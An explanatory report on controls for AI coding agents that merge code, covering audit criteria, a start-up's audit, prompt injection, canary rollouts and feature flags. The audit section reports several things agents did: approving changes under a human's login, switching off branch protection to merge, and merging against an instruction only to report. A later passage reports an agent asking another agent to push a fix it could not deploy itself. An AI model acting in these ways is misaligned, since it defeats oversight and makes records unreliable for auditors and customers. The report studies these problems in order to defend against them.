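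A review agent can help catch errors, but it protects against a dishonest employee only if that employee doesn't control it. Suppose a developer at the invoicing company wants to divert customers' payments to his own bank account. If a colleague has to approve the change, he must deceive or recruit that colleague, but he can act alone if the approval can come from an agent whose instructions he writes.

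Customers can't check such arrangements themselves, so many ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's controls. The standard for these reports is the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), published by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to software, among other steps. The accompanying "points of focus" include approval before a change takes effect and a process for emergencies, but they don't specify how many people must approve a change or that the approver must be a person.

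Auditors may still expect a second party. The audit firm Wolf & Company, in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, interprets a 2022 revision to mean that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. By that standard, an agent that writes the date fix and its only test, then merges the result, would be hard to defend. But the revision left the criteria unchanged, and a company doesn't have to meet every point of focus, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). A company therefore has some freedom to choose its controls, but must show the auditor that they worked.

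SLSA, a security framework for the software supply chain, is stricter. Its *Source* defines four levels of control over source code. The first requires version control, the second a reliable history of who changed what, and the third continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules. At the fourth, two "trusted persons" must agree to the final version of every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an approval from Copilot may satisfy GitHub's branch protection but can't satisfy this requirement.

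The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Read literally, this requires more review when the agent's work is labelled honestly. The date fix needs two human reviewers if the agent opens it under its own name, but only one if the agent uses a developer's login, because the developer then appears to be the uploader.

Under SLSA, an organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from the review requirement if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates a program's external packages, and bots that move code between repositories. A coding agent's software might meet that condition, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its task description, which one person can write. The definition doesn't address this, so a cautious team wouldn't claim the exemption for a general-purpose coding agent.

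### The Bashi AI audit

Bashi AI is a London start-up whose software analyses the finances of companies that want to borrow money. It handles confidential documents and was preparing for a SOC 2 audit when its technical lead, Manji, examined all 786 pull requests it had merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. At least 657 showed signs of agent involvement or came from Manji's account, which agents nearly always operated.

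The engineering team was Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed his colleagues' pull requests and another handled the merges. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own and all used his, which had administrator rights.

The company eventually required merges into the main or production branch to have an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of the test suite. Manji rechecked each merge using GitHub's records rather than assuming that GitHub had enforced the rule. The approval had to be for the exact version that merged, and the tests had to have started and finished on that version before the merge. The table leaves out 63 routine updates by a dependency bot.

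| Period in 2026 | Merges | Had both the approval and the passing tests |
|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, when administrators could mostly bypass the rule | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, with exceptions | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

The perfect score in the third row is less reassuring than it looks because, for 71 of the 263 merges, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and his saved transcripts show that an agent session submitted each of those approvals. The other 192 merges had a valid approval from an engineer's account. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried signs that an agent had helped to write it. GitHub nevertheless records one person as proposing each change and another as approving it.

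Manji had set the agents up to work this way. A session reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed and approved it through Manji's account. Sometimes he had made the decision himself and sometimes he had left it to the session, but he didn't record which. The company therefore can't find out whether a person looked at the changes that received the 71 approvals, and 43 of those changes had already reached production when the study ended.

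An ordinary audit might miss the agent-submitted approvals. If an auditor picked 25 of the 263 merges at random, about seven would probably depend on such an approval, and all 25 would appear to follow the rule. Manji expects an auditor to accept these approvals as his own unless the company explains how it obtained them, and he plans to disclose the practice.

Agents also contributed to the engineers' approvals. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings and decided what to post. The engineer found reviews most useful when they involved testing a change against real data or in repeated runs. In one such check, a new test failed in three of five local runs even though CI had passed.

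The same engineer approved two other changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. Both merged without the fix. GitHub counts an approval even if the reviewer's comment sets a condition, so a reviewer who wants a fix before the merge needs to request changes instead.

### When the rule was off or didn't apply

Agents also changed the protection settings themselves. On 25 September, one session extended the review rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the original number ten seconds later.

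From 30 September, during urgent security work, scripts turned off enforcement for administrators before each merge and turned it back on immediately afterwards. Agents issued every settings change that Manji found in the transcripts, but this doesn't mean they decided to evade the rule. The company had recorded the security work as an emergency. Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 merges into main or production broke the rule. Thirteen were approved afterwards, and four were never approved.

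An emergency procedure can be legitimate under CC8.1, and Manji expects auditors to distinguish late approvals from missing ones. A team would find it harder to keep claiming SLSA's third or fourth level, because if it merges code while a control is off, it has to restart its record of continuous enforcement from a later version.

On 1 October, enforcement was still off for these merges, so the merge script was the only safeguard left. After a re-run of a failed job, the script read a pull request's combined status instead of the required check on the latest version. It then merged four pull requests and wrongly recorded all of them as passing in the company's log. Three had failed their tests, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The four changes weren't necessarily defective, because the failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch.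 The team changed the script to read the required check directly.

The fastest series of merges involved a stack, a chain of pull requests that each build on the one below. On 14 October, agents had divided a redesign of the product's interface into a stack of eight. Only the bottom request was due to merge into main, and each of the others would merge into the working branch beneath it.

One engineer approved all eight pull requests within ten minutes. An agent then ran one command that merged the upper seven, from the top down, in 58 seconds. Each merge added code to the next pull request down, so that pull request's approval applied to an older version and its tests hadn't run on the new one. Six of the seven merged in that state. Their tests started 8 to 11 minutes later, and all passed.

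The company protected only main and production, so GitHub didn't stop these merges. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, went through the full process before it entered main. GitHub cancelled the earlier approval of the bottom pull request, the engineer approved the new version, and the tests passed. Nobody broke the company's rule, and checking only the combined result is a reasonable way to handle a stack. But Manji's account merged six changes with outdated approvals, and the history doesn't record whether the engineer read the combined change as carefully as its parts.

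Written instructions did little to prevent unauthorised actions. In August, an agent merged two pull requests even though it had been instructed to report and take no action. Manji learned of the merges from a routine query, not from the agent's report. A technical mechanism fully enforced only three of the 45 standing corrections that the agents later received.

An audit of one company is limited evidence. The period of full enforcement lasted two weeks, and the 27% figure depends on how one person, Manji, organised the agents he directed. He also chose which incidents to record, wrote the paper with Claude's help and manages the two engineers he surveyed. He had transcripts only from his own machine, so he couldn't check whether agents had also submitted any of the engineers' approvals.

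The counts of approvals and tests are more trustworthy than the account of the incidents because they come from GitHub's records and an engineer could recalculate them, but no auditor has assessed the evidence. Manji also didn't compare how often the changes in each group were defective, so the audit shows a weakness in the company's records and controls but provides no evidence that the 71 changes were worse than the rest.

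### What would each remedy enforce?

Bashi AI had corrected its merge script by the end of the study, but most of Manji's other proposals remain untested. The table lists the main ones.

| Remedy | What it enforces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for each agent | The agent acts under its own name, with only the rights that the company gives that account | On GitHub, permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews |
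| Required approval from a code owner, with only people on the list | A named person's account must approve the change | Whether that person read it |
| Protection settings that agents can't change | An agent can't suspend the rule before a merge | Whether a human administrator suspends it |
| A required check on the exact version to be merged | The tests passed on that version | Whether the tests are any good |

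These remedies depend on one another. A code owner is someone whose approval the platform can require for particular files. That requirement guarantees a human decision only if no agent can use the code owner's login. The list of code owners is a file in the repository, so a person must also approve changes to it. An agent with administrator rights could remove the approval requirement.

GitHub can also require approval of the latest push from someone other than the person who made it. This prevents an author from adding unreviewed changes after the review. It might have blocked some of the 71 merges, because Manji's account had both approved the change and updated the branch. He hasn't tested whether GitHub treats such an update as a push that needs a new approval.

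A company can let an agent assess pull requests without counting its assessment as an approval. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but GitHub doesn't count this assessment towards the merge requirements.

The invoicing company may still want to merge some changes without a person's involvement. If its policy allows this for help pages, it should let an agent approve or merge those changes under the agent's own account, and describe the arrangement to its auditor. The record would then be accurate, and customers could decide whether to accept the arrangement. Letting the agent approve changes under a developer's name would be just as fast, but it would mislead anyone who later relied on the record.

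The company should also check that its rules worked. Manji's check of 786 pull requests needed only about a thousand queries to GitHub, so a program could repeat it every night. The program should report each branch separately, since an overall rate could hide the unprotected ones. The company also needs its own log of changes to the protection settings. Manji had to reconstruct these changes from the team's notes and the agents' transcripts because GitHub's audit log wasn't available on his plan. He recommends recording who made each decision in a channel that the agents can't use, since a note that an agent can write isn't independent evidence of what a person decided.

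### When the agent reads text from strangers

The date fix began with a complaint from a customer. If the agent reads such complaints, an attacker could pose as a customer and include instructions for the agent. This is prompt injection, which Vercel tries to keep out of its risk classifier. If the agent can also merge code, the attacker could get code into the product without an account at the company. Clinton lists this among the threats that Anthropic designs its controls against, along with malicious outside packages that an agent trusts.

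Tests give little protection here because a malicious change need not break anything they check. A review agent may help, but if it reads the same complaint, the hidden instructions could influence it too. The company therefore needs to limit what the coding agent could do if an attacker controlled it completely.

The usual approach is least privilege, which means giving each user only the access that the work requires. NIST also applies the principle to processes acting on a user's behalf, which would include a coding agent. To write the date fix, the agent needs to read the invoicing code, save its work on its own branch and open a pull request. It doesn't need to merge the request, change branch protection or read the production database passwords. If the agent has only the access it needs, an attacker who took it over could propose a malicious change but couldn't merge it directly.

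This separation achieves much less if auto-merge accepts anything that passes the tests, because GitHub will then complete the attacker's merge even if the agent has no merge rights. A sensible rule would require a person's approval whenever the agent's task included text from outside the company, even if the change looks low-risk. For the date fix, an employee could also rewrite the complaint as a short issue and give the agent only that. The employee might copy a malicious instruction by mistake, but would at least have a chance to notice it.

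Credentials can cause similar trouble in the automated systems around a repository. In 2025, a malicious prompt turned up in the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. AWS attributed this to "an inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the project's build configuration, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. The token, a credential for automated access to GitHub, had the wrong permissions for its job. AWS's explanation doesn't involve a coding agent merging its own work, but an agent whose token is too permissive could do similar damage, whether an attacker misled it or it made a mistake.

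An agent may also be able to cause changes that its own permissions don't allow. Clinton describes an agent that investigates incidents at Anthropic. It can read production logs, write documents and post messages in company channels, but it can't deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent that could write code and, on its own initiative, asked it over Slack to push the fix. No attacker was involved, and a human review step caught the attempt. A list of the first agent's permissions would not have revealed this route. A company has to consider which other agents its agent can contact and what those agents can do.

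Anthropic responded by limiting what agents can access and do instead of relying on instructions. It also logs approvals, tool calls and messages between agents, and raises alerts when agents behave unexpectedly. Agents that write code on remote machines can connect only to approved network destinations. An agent that follows a hidden instruction would have fewer places to send confidential data, though this restriction alone wouldn't stop it from writing a harmful change.

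An approval check is unreliable if the agent can alter the evidence being checked. In Anthropic's published example, a script runs before Claude releases software to production and blocks the release unless someone has approved a change ticket, a formal request, for that exact version. Anthropic warns that this works only if the agent can't write to the ticket records. An agent with a manager's login for the ticket system could approve its own request, much as the sessions at Bashi AI could approve pull requests as Manji.

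The script also identifies the production system by the name someone gave its connection, so a mislabelled connection could make it treat a production release as a test. Anthropic therefore advises having the production server check the ticket as well. That check is stronger because it runs on the machine that carries out the release, where an agent on a developer's computer can't edit it.

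## How much does a staged rollout catch?

A change can have every approval and still be wrong, and some faults appear only under real traffic. A staged rollout limits how many customers such a fault affects before the company notices it. The invoicing company might deploy the date fix to servers that handle 1% of requests and keep the old version on the rest. A program then compares the two versions' error rates, response times and perhaps business measures, such as how many invoices customers send. If the new version looks no worse after a set time in this first stage, called the canary, the program gives it 10% of requests, then half, then all. If it looks worse, the program pauses the rollout or returns everyone to the old version.

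The two versions need to run at the same time because errors also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the change. On a cloud platform, for example, customers may create more virtual machines on weekdays, and more of those requests then fail. Anyone who compared the new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday would wrongly attribute the extra failures to the change.

Google Cloud updates its own services in waves. The first wave contains a few copies of a service, and later ones are larger and update several locations at once. At each step, an automated system compares copies running the new version with a control group. If any health signal fails, the rollout tool pauses the step or rolls it back. Each step includes "bake time", a wait meant to expose faults that take time to appear. No new wave starts at night or at the weekend. A rollout typically takes a week.

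Smaller companies can use free tools for the comparison, such as Kayenta, which Google and Netflix released in 2018. It compares measures the user chooses, like memory use and error rates, and combines the results into one score. Before its release, engineers commonly judged a canary by looking at logs and graphs (SiliconANGLE, 2018).

### How long must a canary run?

A canary has to handle enough requests to distinguish a fault from bad luck. Suppose the old version fails on 0.1% of requests and the new one on 0.2%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. Each version then needs roughly this many requests:

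n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. The answer is about 23,500 requests per version, which takes 39 minutes if the canary receives 10 requests a second. The time depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| New version's failure rate (old version: 0.1%) | Requests per version | Time at 10 requests a second |
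|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 | 2 minutes |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| 0.15% | 78,000 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.11% | 1.6 million | 46 hours |

If the canary receives 1% of the traffic, a doubled failure rate causes about 24 extra failures in those 39 minutes, compared with about 2,350 under full deployment.

The old version usually handles far more traffic than the canary, which reduces the number of requests the canary needs. With a very large control group, the canary needs only about 10,000 requests to detect a doubling, which takes 17 minutes at ten requests a second. But that is a lot of traffic for a small company's canary. A service with a million requests a day receives only about 12 a second in total, so a canary with 5% of its traffic would need 11 hours to handle 23,500. The company could use a larger canary, but that would expose more customers to the new version.

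The formula also assumes that failures are independent and that the company watches one measure. Customers often retry a failed request and fail again, so 20 failures may come from only three or four customers. And if the company watches 20 independent measures at the 5% level, a harmless change has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. To lower that chance to 5%, the company needs a much stricter threshold for each measure, which raises the requirement to about 45,000 requests, or 75 minutes.

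Rare faults take longer still. By the rule of three, a fault that affects one request in 100,000 needs about 300,000 requests to appear at least once with 95% probability, which takes over eight hours at 10 requests a second. Nobody may notice it even then, because the fault adds an average of only three failures to about 300 ordinary ones. A monitoring system could pick out the extra failures only if they looked different, for example because they produced an error message that the old version never did.

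### What Microsoft's system caught

The most detailed detection figures come from *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system that monitors rollouts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Azure sends updates through three smaller environments, called Stage, Canary and Pilot, before wider production, and Gandalf can stop them at any point. A fast check takes about five minutes and looks for problems within an hour of each update. A slower check takes about three hours and covers 30 days.

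Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on machines that host customers' programs. Its alarms were correct 92.4% of the time. Of the rollouts it flagged as suspicious, it stopped 99.2% before production and the rest early in production.

The paper also reports 100% recall, by which it means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Recall usually means the share of all bad rollouts caught, so Gandalf could have missed smaller faults without lowering this figure. For the services that manage the platform, Gandalf raised 39 alarms over more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two of the alarms were false, and Gandalf missed two real problems. Li and colleagues give a recall of 99.8%, apparently by counting the two misses as a share of all deployments. By the usual definition, recall was about 95%, because Gandalf caught 37 of 39 known problems.

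That is still a very good result. Most of the faults were ones that simulated tests are bad at catching. The most common were incompatibilities and changes that broke something another component relied on. The incompatibilities arose because engineers had tested an update with the latest hardware or software, but some machines had older versions. In one case, an update to a disk service exposed a bug in another component in a single French region, and Gandalf's alarm limited the damage to three customer subscriptions.

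Both misses were due to poor information. In one, the logs were incomplete, and in the other, the faulty component reported a generic timeout instead of a specific error. This is a reason to worry about agent-written code that silently ignores errors, like the code an outside reader found in StrongDM's program. Such code may pass its tests and then fail without the canary detecting it.

People can also overrule the system when it is right. Gandalf stopped one update in the Canary regions, but the team said the failures were unrelated to its change, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again in the Pilot regions. The team then investigated and found that its change had caused the failures.

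The invoicing company can't expect to catch 95% of its own faults. Azure's engineers had reviewed and extensively tested their updates, and Gandalf detects problems such as crashes and failed requests, which are easier to spot than a wrong date. Microsoft also has far more traffic to compare.

### Dozens of merges a day

If every change must run as a canary for 39 minutes and the company tests one at a time, it can deploy 12 changes in an eight-hour day, or 36 in 24 hours. Agents that merge 60 changes a day would soon create a long queue.

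The company could deploy changes in batches, but if each change has a 2% chance of a fault that the canary would detect, 18% of batches of ten will contain at least one such fault. Each rollback will then remove the good changes too. To find one bad change in a batch of 16, the company can deploy half the batch, see whether the fault appears, and keep halving, which takes four more canaries and over two and a half hours. Running several canaries at once on separate servers is faster, but it puts more customers on new code, and one canary can disturb another through a shared database.

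Azure already had this problem in 2018, when it made more than 300 deployments a day and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received several on the same day, so Gandalf has to identify which update caused a fault. It groups error messages by type and estimates how often each type normally occurs. When one type becomes unusually common, Gandalf compares its timing with recent updates. It treats an update as a more likely cause if the machine received it shortly before the fault, and a less likely one if it arrived afterwards.

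Gandalf assigns more blame to recent updates. It counts the faults that follow an update within an hour, a day, three days and the whole period since, and weights these counts 8, 4, 2 and 1. A fault in the first hour is included in all four counts, for a total weight of 15. A fault that begins on the second day is included only in the last two, for a weight of 3, so it gets about a fifth of the score it would have got if it had appeared at once.

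Gandalf then checks where the faults occurred. Suppose an error appears on 50 machines, of which 45 had received update A and 20 update B. Gandalf's threshold is 80% of the affected machines, so it keeps update A as a possible cause, at 90%, and drops update B, at 40%. Li and colleagues found that this check raised precision by 77%. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to stop the rollout.

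This method can still attribute a failure to the wrong change. One faulty update deleted an important folder but caused no immediate trouble. A later update failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf identified the later update as the cause. An agent asked to fix that failure might well edit the later update and leave the faulty one in place.

Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, reports that its incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026, while its pull requests rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level. Incidents per pull request therefore fell by about 30%, but its engineers had 73% more incidents to deal with. Honeycomb says that these outages did less damage because of reviews, scheduled deployments, feature flags and limited permissions, but it doesn't separate the effect of each.

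### Faults that leave the measurements unchanged

Whether a canary catches a faulty date fix depends on how the fix fails. If it crashes on old accounts with no country, which make one request in 200, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. A canary with 10 requests a second would probably detect that in under four minutes. But if the fix writes the wrong due date on an invoice entered by an American bookkeeper, the request still succeeds in the normal time, so the canary looks healthy.

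A business measure might reveal the mistake, such as how often customers correct a due date soon after creating an invoice, but someone has to think of that before the rollout. Late payments would take weeks to show up. Meanwhile, the new version would keep saving wrong dates to the database, and switching it off wouldn't correct them.

A security hole can even make a canary look better than the old version. If a change removes a permission check, requests the program used to reject now succeed, so the error rate may fall. Ordinary customers rarely try to open other people's invoices, and an attacker may not discover the hole until long after the rollout ends.

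A short canary can miss faults that develop slowly. Suppose a change leaks 50 megabytes of memory an hour on a server with 4 gigabytes to spare. After 39 minutes it has used about 33 megabytes, too little for anyone to notice. The server doesn't run out of memory for more than three days. Google Cloud's bake time and Gandalf's 30-day check are meant to catch such faults. Gandalf once traced operating system crashes to a network update that had reached the machines one to three days earlier. An upgrade script had skipped one type of hardware, which left old firmware running with a new driver.

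Other faults appear only when enough of the traffic uses the new version. If the date fix makes a database query ten times slower, a canary with 1% of requests adds little work to the shared database, but the same query could overload it when half the traffic switches over. The company therefore has to check each later stage as carefully as the first, instead of going straight from 1% to 100%.

Small groups of customers are easier to protect if the company measures their failures separately. Suppose one request in 2,000 comes from customers who use a particular accounting package, and the change makes 20% of their requests fail. The overall failure rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%, which takes the canary 46 hours to detect. Within that group, about 30 requests are enough to detect the problem, and the canary would receive them in under two hours. Google Cloud similarly groups related customer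 workloads and raises an alert when one group's performance departs from normal. But measuring more groups produces more false alarms, and the company has to know which groups to define.

Google Cloud keeps monitoring a service after its rollout because some faults appear late. It has found that a bad rollout is still the most likely cause of an incident even if nothing went wrong at first, so it tells incident responders to roll back a recent change unless they can rule it out as the cause.

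### When an update skips the stages

A staged rollout protects customers only from changes that go through it. Two of the largest outages of recent years began with updates that reached everyone almost at once, though neither involved a coding agent merging its own pull request.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a file of detection rules that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. In its analysis of the failure, CrowdStrike explained that it released its security program to customers in stages but sent the program's detection rules to all of them at once. The new rules used a 21st input field, but the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. Earlier tests had allowed any value in that field, so the program never had to read it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many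 of the computers had to be repaired by hand. If it had first sent the file to one machine in a thousand, perhaps 8,500 would have crashed, and the company would have seen them stop responding within minutes.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025. According to its report, engineers had changed the permissions on a database, and a query then began to return duplicate rows. These rows doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's servers use to recognise bots. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed.

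Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, but this did little good because its system regenerated the file every few minutes and sent each new version to the entire network. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so some versions were good and others bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally after about three hours.

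Cloudflare responded with a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which included a plan to roll out configuration changes gradually, as the company already did with new software. The AI reviewers described earlier are also part of the programme. They might catch a faulty change, but a reviewer that sees only an edit to database permissions is unlikely to check for a limit in another program.

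If a company stages its code but lets agents edit settings, pricing tables or detection rules directly, those edits skip the staged rollout in the same way. Google Cloud sends configurations, changes to database structure and access lists through the same process as code.

### Testing after the merge

Most companies run their main tests before a merge. Anthropic now does much of its automated testing between merge and deployment, because it merges too many changes for a merge queue to handle. Anthropic (2026) says it averaged about 2,500 merges a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 in September. The second figure may describe its busiest days. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart of daily merges, which shows about 17,000 in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th.

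At 30,000 merges a day, a new change would join a merge queue about every three seconds. If the tests take ten minutes, around 208 changes must be in testing at any moment, and one failure means retesting every change behind it. Even if each change has only a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all 208 pass is about 12%.

The queue also needs to lock the repository while it merges. *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, @IT's Japanese summary of Anthropic's post, reports that this doesn't work when thousands of changes merge in parallel. Anthropic therefore focuses on automated tests between merge and deployment, and Claude quickly fixes the resulting conflicts.

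Testing the main branch after merging checks the combination of changes that the company is about to deploy, so it can catch conflicts between changes if a test uses them together. But the main branch may be broken for a while, and other agents may build on the faulty code before anyone repairs it. A failure is also harder to trace. If the company tests the main branch every ten minutes, each run covers about 208 new merges, and finding one faulty merge by repeatedly halving that group takes up to eight more runs.

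This arrangement makes the merge itself less important, because a bad change in the main branch harms no customer until the company deploys it. The check before deployment then has to catch the bad changes that a required check would otherwise catch before the merge. An agent must not be able to skip the deployment check, which also has every weakness of the tests.

Google Cloud runs most tests before the merge, then periodically runs larger ones on everything that has changed since the last run. The larger tests include ones with simulated customer workloads, deliberate failures and heavy load, which would take too long to run on every proposed change. When one of these fails, the system can often identify the change that caused the failure and roll it back automatically.

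Running fewer tests per change is another way to keep up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's CI jobs grew 25-fold in six months. Anthropic uses a service that selects the tests a change could affect, and had to patch it three times before finding a lasting solution. Selecting tests saves much computing, but it can mistakenly skip the test that would have failed.

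At least one team at Anthropic, Claude Code, still uses a merge queue, according to @IT. After employees have tried new behaviour, it normally goes to a public channel called "latest" and then to one called "stable". These stages give a less reliable comparison than a random canary. Employees probably use the product differently from customers, and if users choose their own channel, those on "latest" may be more tolerant of faults or quicker to report them.

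Most companies merge far fewer changes than Anthropic. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that its customers' code pushes rose 50% in a year and their CI runs rose 40%. GitLab, which is developing a source control system for agents, warns that merge queues are coming under pressure, and Anthropic expects other companies to have similar problems within six to twelve months. The invoicing company merges 60 changes a day and its test suite takes ten minutes, so it needs ten hours of testing a day. A queue that tests two changes at a time can finish that in five hours, so the company has little to gain from merging changes before testing them.

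## What can feature flags and rollback undo?

If the date fix turns out to be wrong, feature flags and rollback are good ways for the invoicing company to stop further damage, but they do little to repair the damage already done.

### How a flag works

With a feature flag, the agent keeps the old code and puts the new code beside it, behind a condition:

```python
def due_date(text, account):
    if flag_is_on("country-dates", account):
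        return parse_date(text, account.country)    # new
    return parse_date_month_first(text)             # old
```

The company can merge and deploy this with the flag off, which puts the new code on the servers while every customer still gets the old behaviour. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, explains that the program can evaluate the flag separately for each request. A team might turn the flag on for its own employees, then for a random 1% of users, then for everyone. The program can choose the 1% by a calculation on the user's ID, so the same customer always gets the same version and doesn't see 3 April on one page and 4 March on the next.

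If the servers fetch flag settings while they run, someone can turn the new code off within seconds. The company has two slower ways to withdraw a change:

| Method | Time | What it withdraws | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the flag off | Often seconds | The behaviour behind the flag | The new code, inactive on the servers |
| Roll back the deployment | Usually minutes | Everything deployed since the previous version | The faulty change in the main branch |
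| Revert the pull request | As long as CI and a deployment take | One change | Later changes that relied on it, which may now break |

A rollback also removes the good changes in the same deployment, and the next deployment brings back the faulty change unless someone has reverted or fixed it.

All three methods work well for faults that do no lasting damage. *Agent responsibly* (Binshtok, 2026) gives the example of an agent's database query that passes its tests but scans every row in production. The database recovers once the company withdraws the query. But none of the methods restores data that the new code has changed or deleted.

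### A renamed column

Suppose the invoices table keeps each due date in a column called `due`, and an agent's change renames it `due_date`. All the servers share one database, so the rename affects them all at once. Any server still running the old version fails when it queries `due`, which no longer exists. Early in a staged rollout, that could affect 99% of requests, and the canary would look much healthier than the old version.

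A flag around the new code doesn't help, because the old code needs `due`. Rolling back the canary makes its requests fail too. Someone has to rename the column back, which repairs everything because a simple rename loses no data.

Some migration tools can't distinguish a renamed column from a deleted one, so when an agent renames `due` to `due_date`, they may delete `due` and create an empty `due_date`. The agent's tests still pass if they create a dozen invoices after the migration has run. In production, 40 million invoices lose their due dates. Turning off the flag, rolling back the servers and reverting the pull request don't restore the dates, and reversing the migration only creates an empty `due`.

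The company now has to restore the dates from a backup. If it made the last one at 2 a.m. and the migration ran at 11 a.m., it can copy most of the dates back. Dates that customers entered or changed in those nine hours are gone, unless the database also keeps a log of every write.

A safer way to rename a column is to split the work into several pull requests and deploy each one before starting the next. Programmers call this sequence expand, migrate and contract.

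| Step | What changes | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | Add an empty `due_date` column beside `due` | Delete the new column |
| Migrate: write both | Save every new date in both columns, but still read `due` | Roll back, and fill any gaps in `due_date` before trying again |
| Migrate: copy | Copy the old dates across in small batches, then compare the columns | Clear the copied dates and start again |
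| Migrate: switch | Use a flag to read `due_date`, while still writing both | Turn the flag off, since `due` is still up to date |
| Contract | Stop writing `due`, wait, then delete it | Copy newer dates back into `due` or, after the deletion, use a backup |

Old code can ignore an added column, so the company can expand the database well before the release. *Decoupling Deployment and Release* includes "database migration, expansion only" among the preparations a team can make while a feature is still hidden. The only step the company can't easily reverse is deleting the old column, and that deletion can wait for weeks.

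An agent asked to rename a column may well make the whole change in one pull request. CI can catch this by blocking any migration that renames or deletes a column until a person approves it.

### Effects outside the database

Suppose the company turns the date fix on for 5% of its customers, and those customers email 400 invoices with wrong due dates before anyone notices. Turning the flag off stops the new code from producing more invoices, but the clients who received those 400 still have the wrong date. To send corrections, the company has to know which invoices the new code produced. That is easy if the program saved the flag's setting with each invoice, and can be hard otherwise.

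If the program has already queued payment reminders, more wrong dates may go out after the flag is turned off. *AI Coding Is Faster. Why Is Shipping Still Hard?*, an article by the feature flag vendor FeatBit, recommends deciding before the release what to do about existing data, requests in progress and queued work.

Other effects are harder to correct. The company can refund a customer it charged twice, but that won't necessarily cover the customer's overdraft fee. It can close a security hole, but anyone who copied confidential data still has it. And if it has published a new field that other companies' programs can read, turning the flag off may break those programs.

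*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before enabling a change, and controlling them more strictly. It also treats rollback as a procedure that a team should test. Hodgson shows how to test the program with a flag on and with it off, but the company should also test switching between them:

```python
def test_turning_the_flag_off_again():
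    set_flag("country-dates", True)
    invoice = create_invoice("03/04/2026", british_account)
    set_flag("country-dates", False)
    assert open_invoice(invoice.id).due_date == date(2026, 4, 3)
```

This test fails if the old code can't open an invoice that the new code saved, or misreads its date. Separate tests of the two settings could miss both problems.

### Code that the flag doesn't control

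A flag controls only the code behind its condition. If the agent also edits a helper function that the old and new code share, turning the flag off leaves that edit in effect. The article *Feature Flag* advises guarding only the entry points that lead users to a feature, not every piece of its code. This keeps the program readable, but a scheduled job that reaches the new code by another route will run it even when the flag is off.

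An agent may also leave the flag out. *AgentX* (2026), which describes agents that propose, write and test changes to a recommender system, lists this among the main ways such changes go wrong. The code can do what the proposal asked but be on by default, so it affects live traffic before anyone has reviewed it.

Human programmers also release code without flags. On 12 June 2025, such code caused many of Google Cloud's services to fail around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's full incident report. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a check to Service Control, the program that decides whether to accept each request to Google's services. Google released the new code region by region, but it ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so it never ran during the staged rollout. On 12 June, a policy change with blank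 fields entered the database, and Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

The new code did have an off switch, which Google calls a "red-button". Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had turned the code off everywhere within 40. Some larger regions took longer to recover, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one case, because the restarting programs overloaded a database they all depended on.

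Google's report argues that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, because engineers would have enabled the code gradually, starting with internal projects. That is plausible, but the crash also required a policy with blank fields. If engineers had turned the flag on everywhere before testing such a policy, the outage would probably have been much the same. Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default. It also promised to spread policy data gradually, which addresses the worldwide failure more directly.

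### Old flags and wrong defaults

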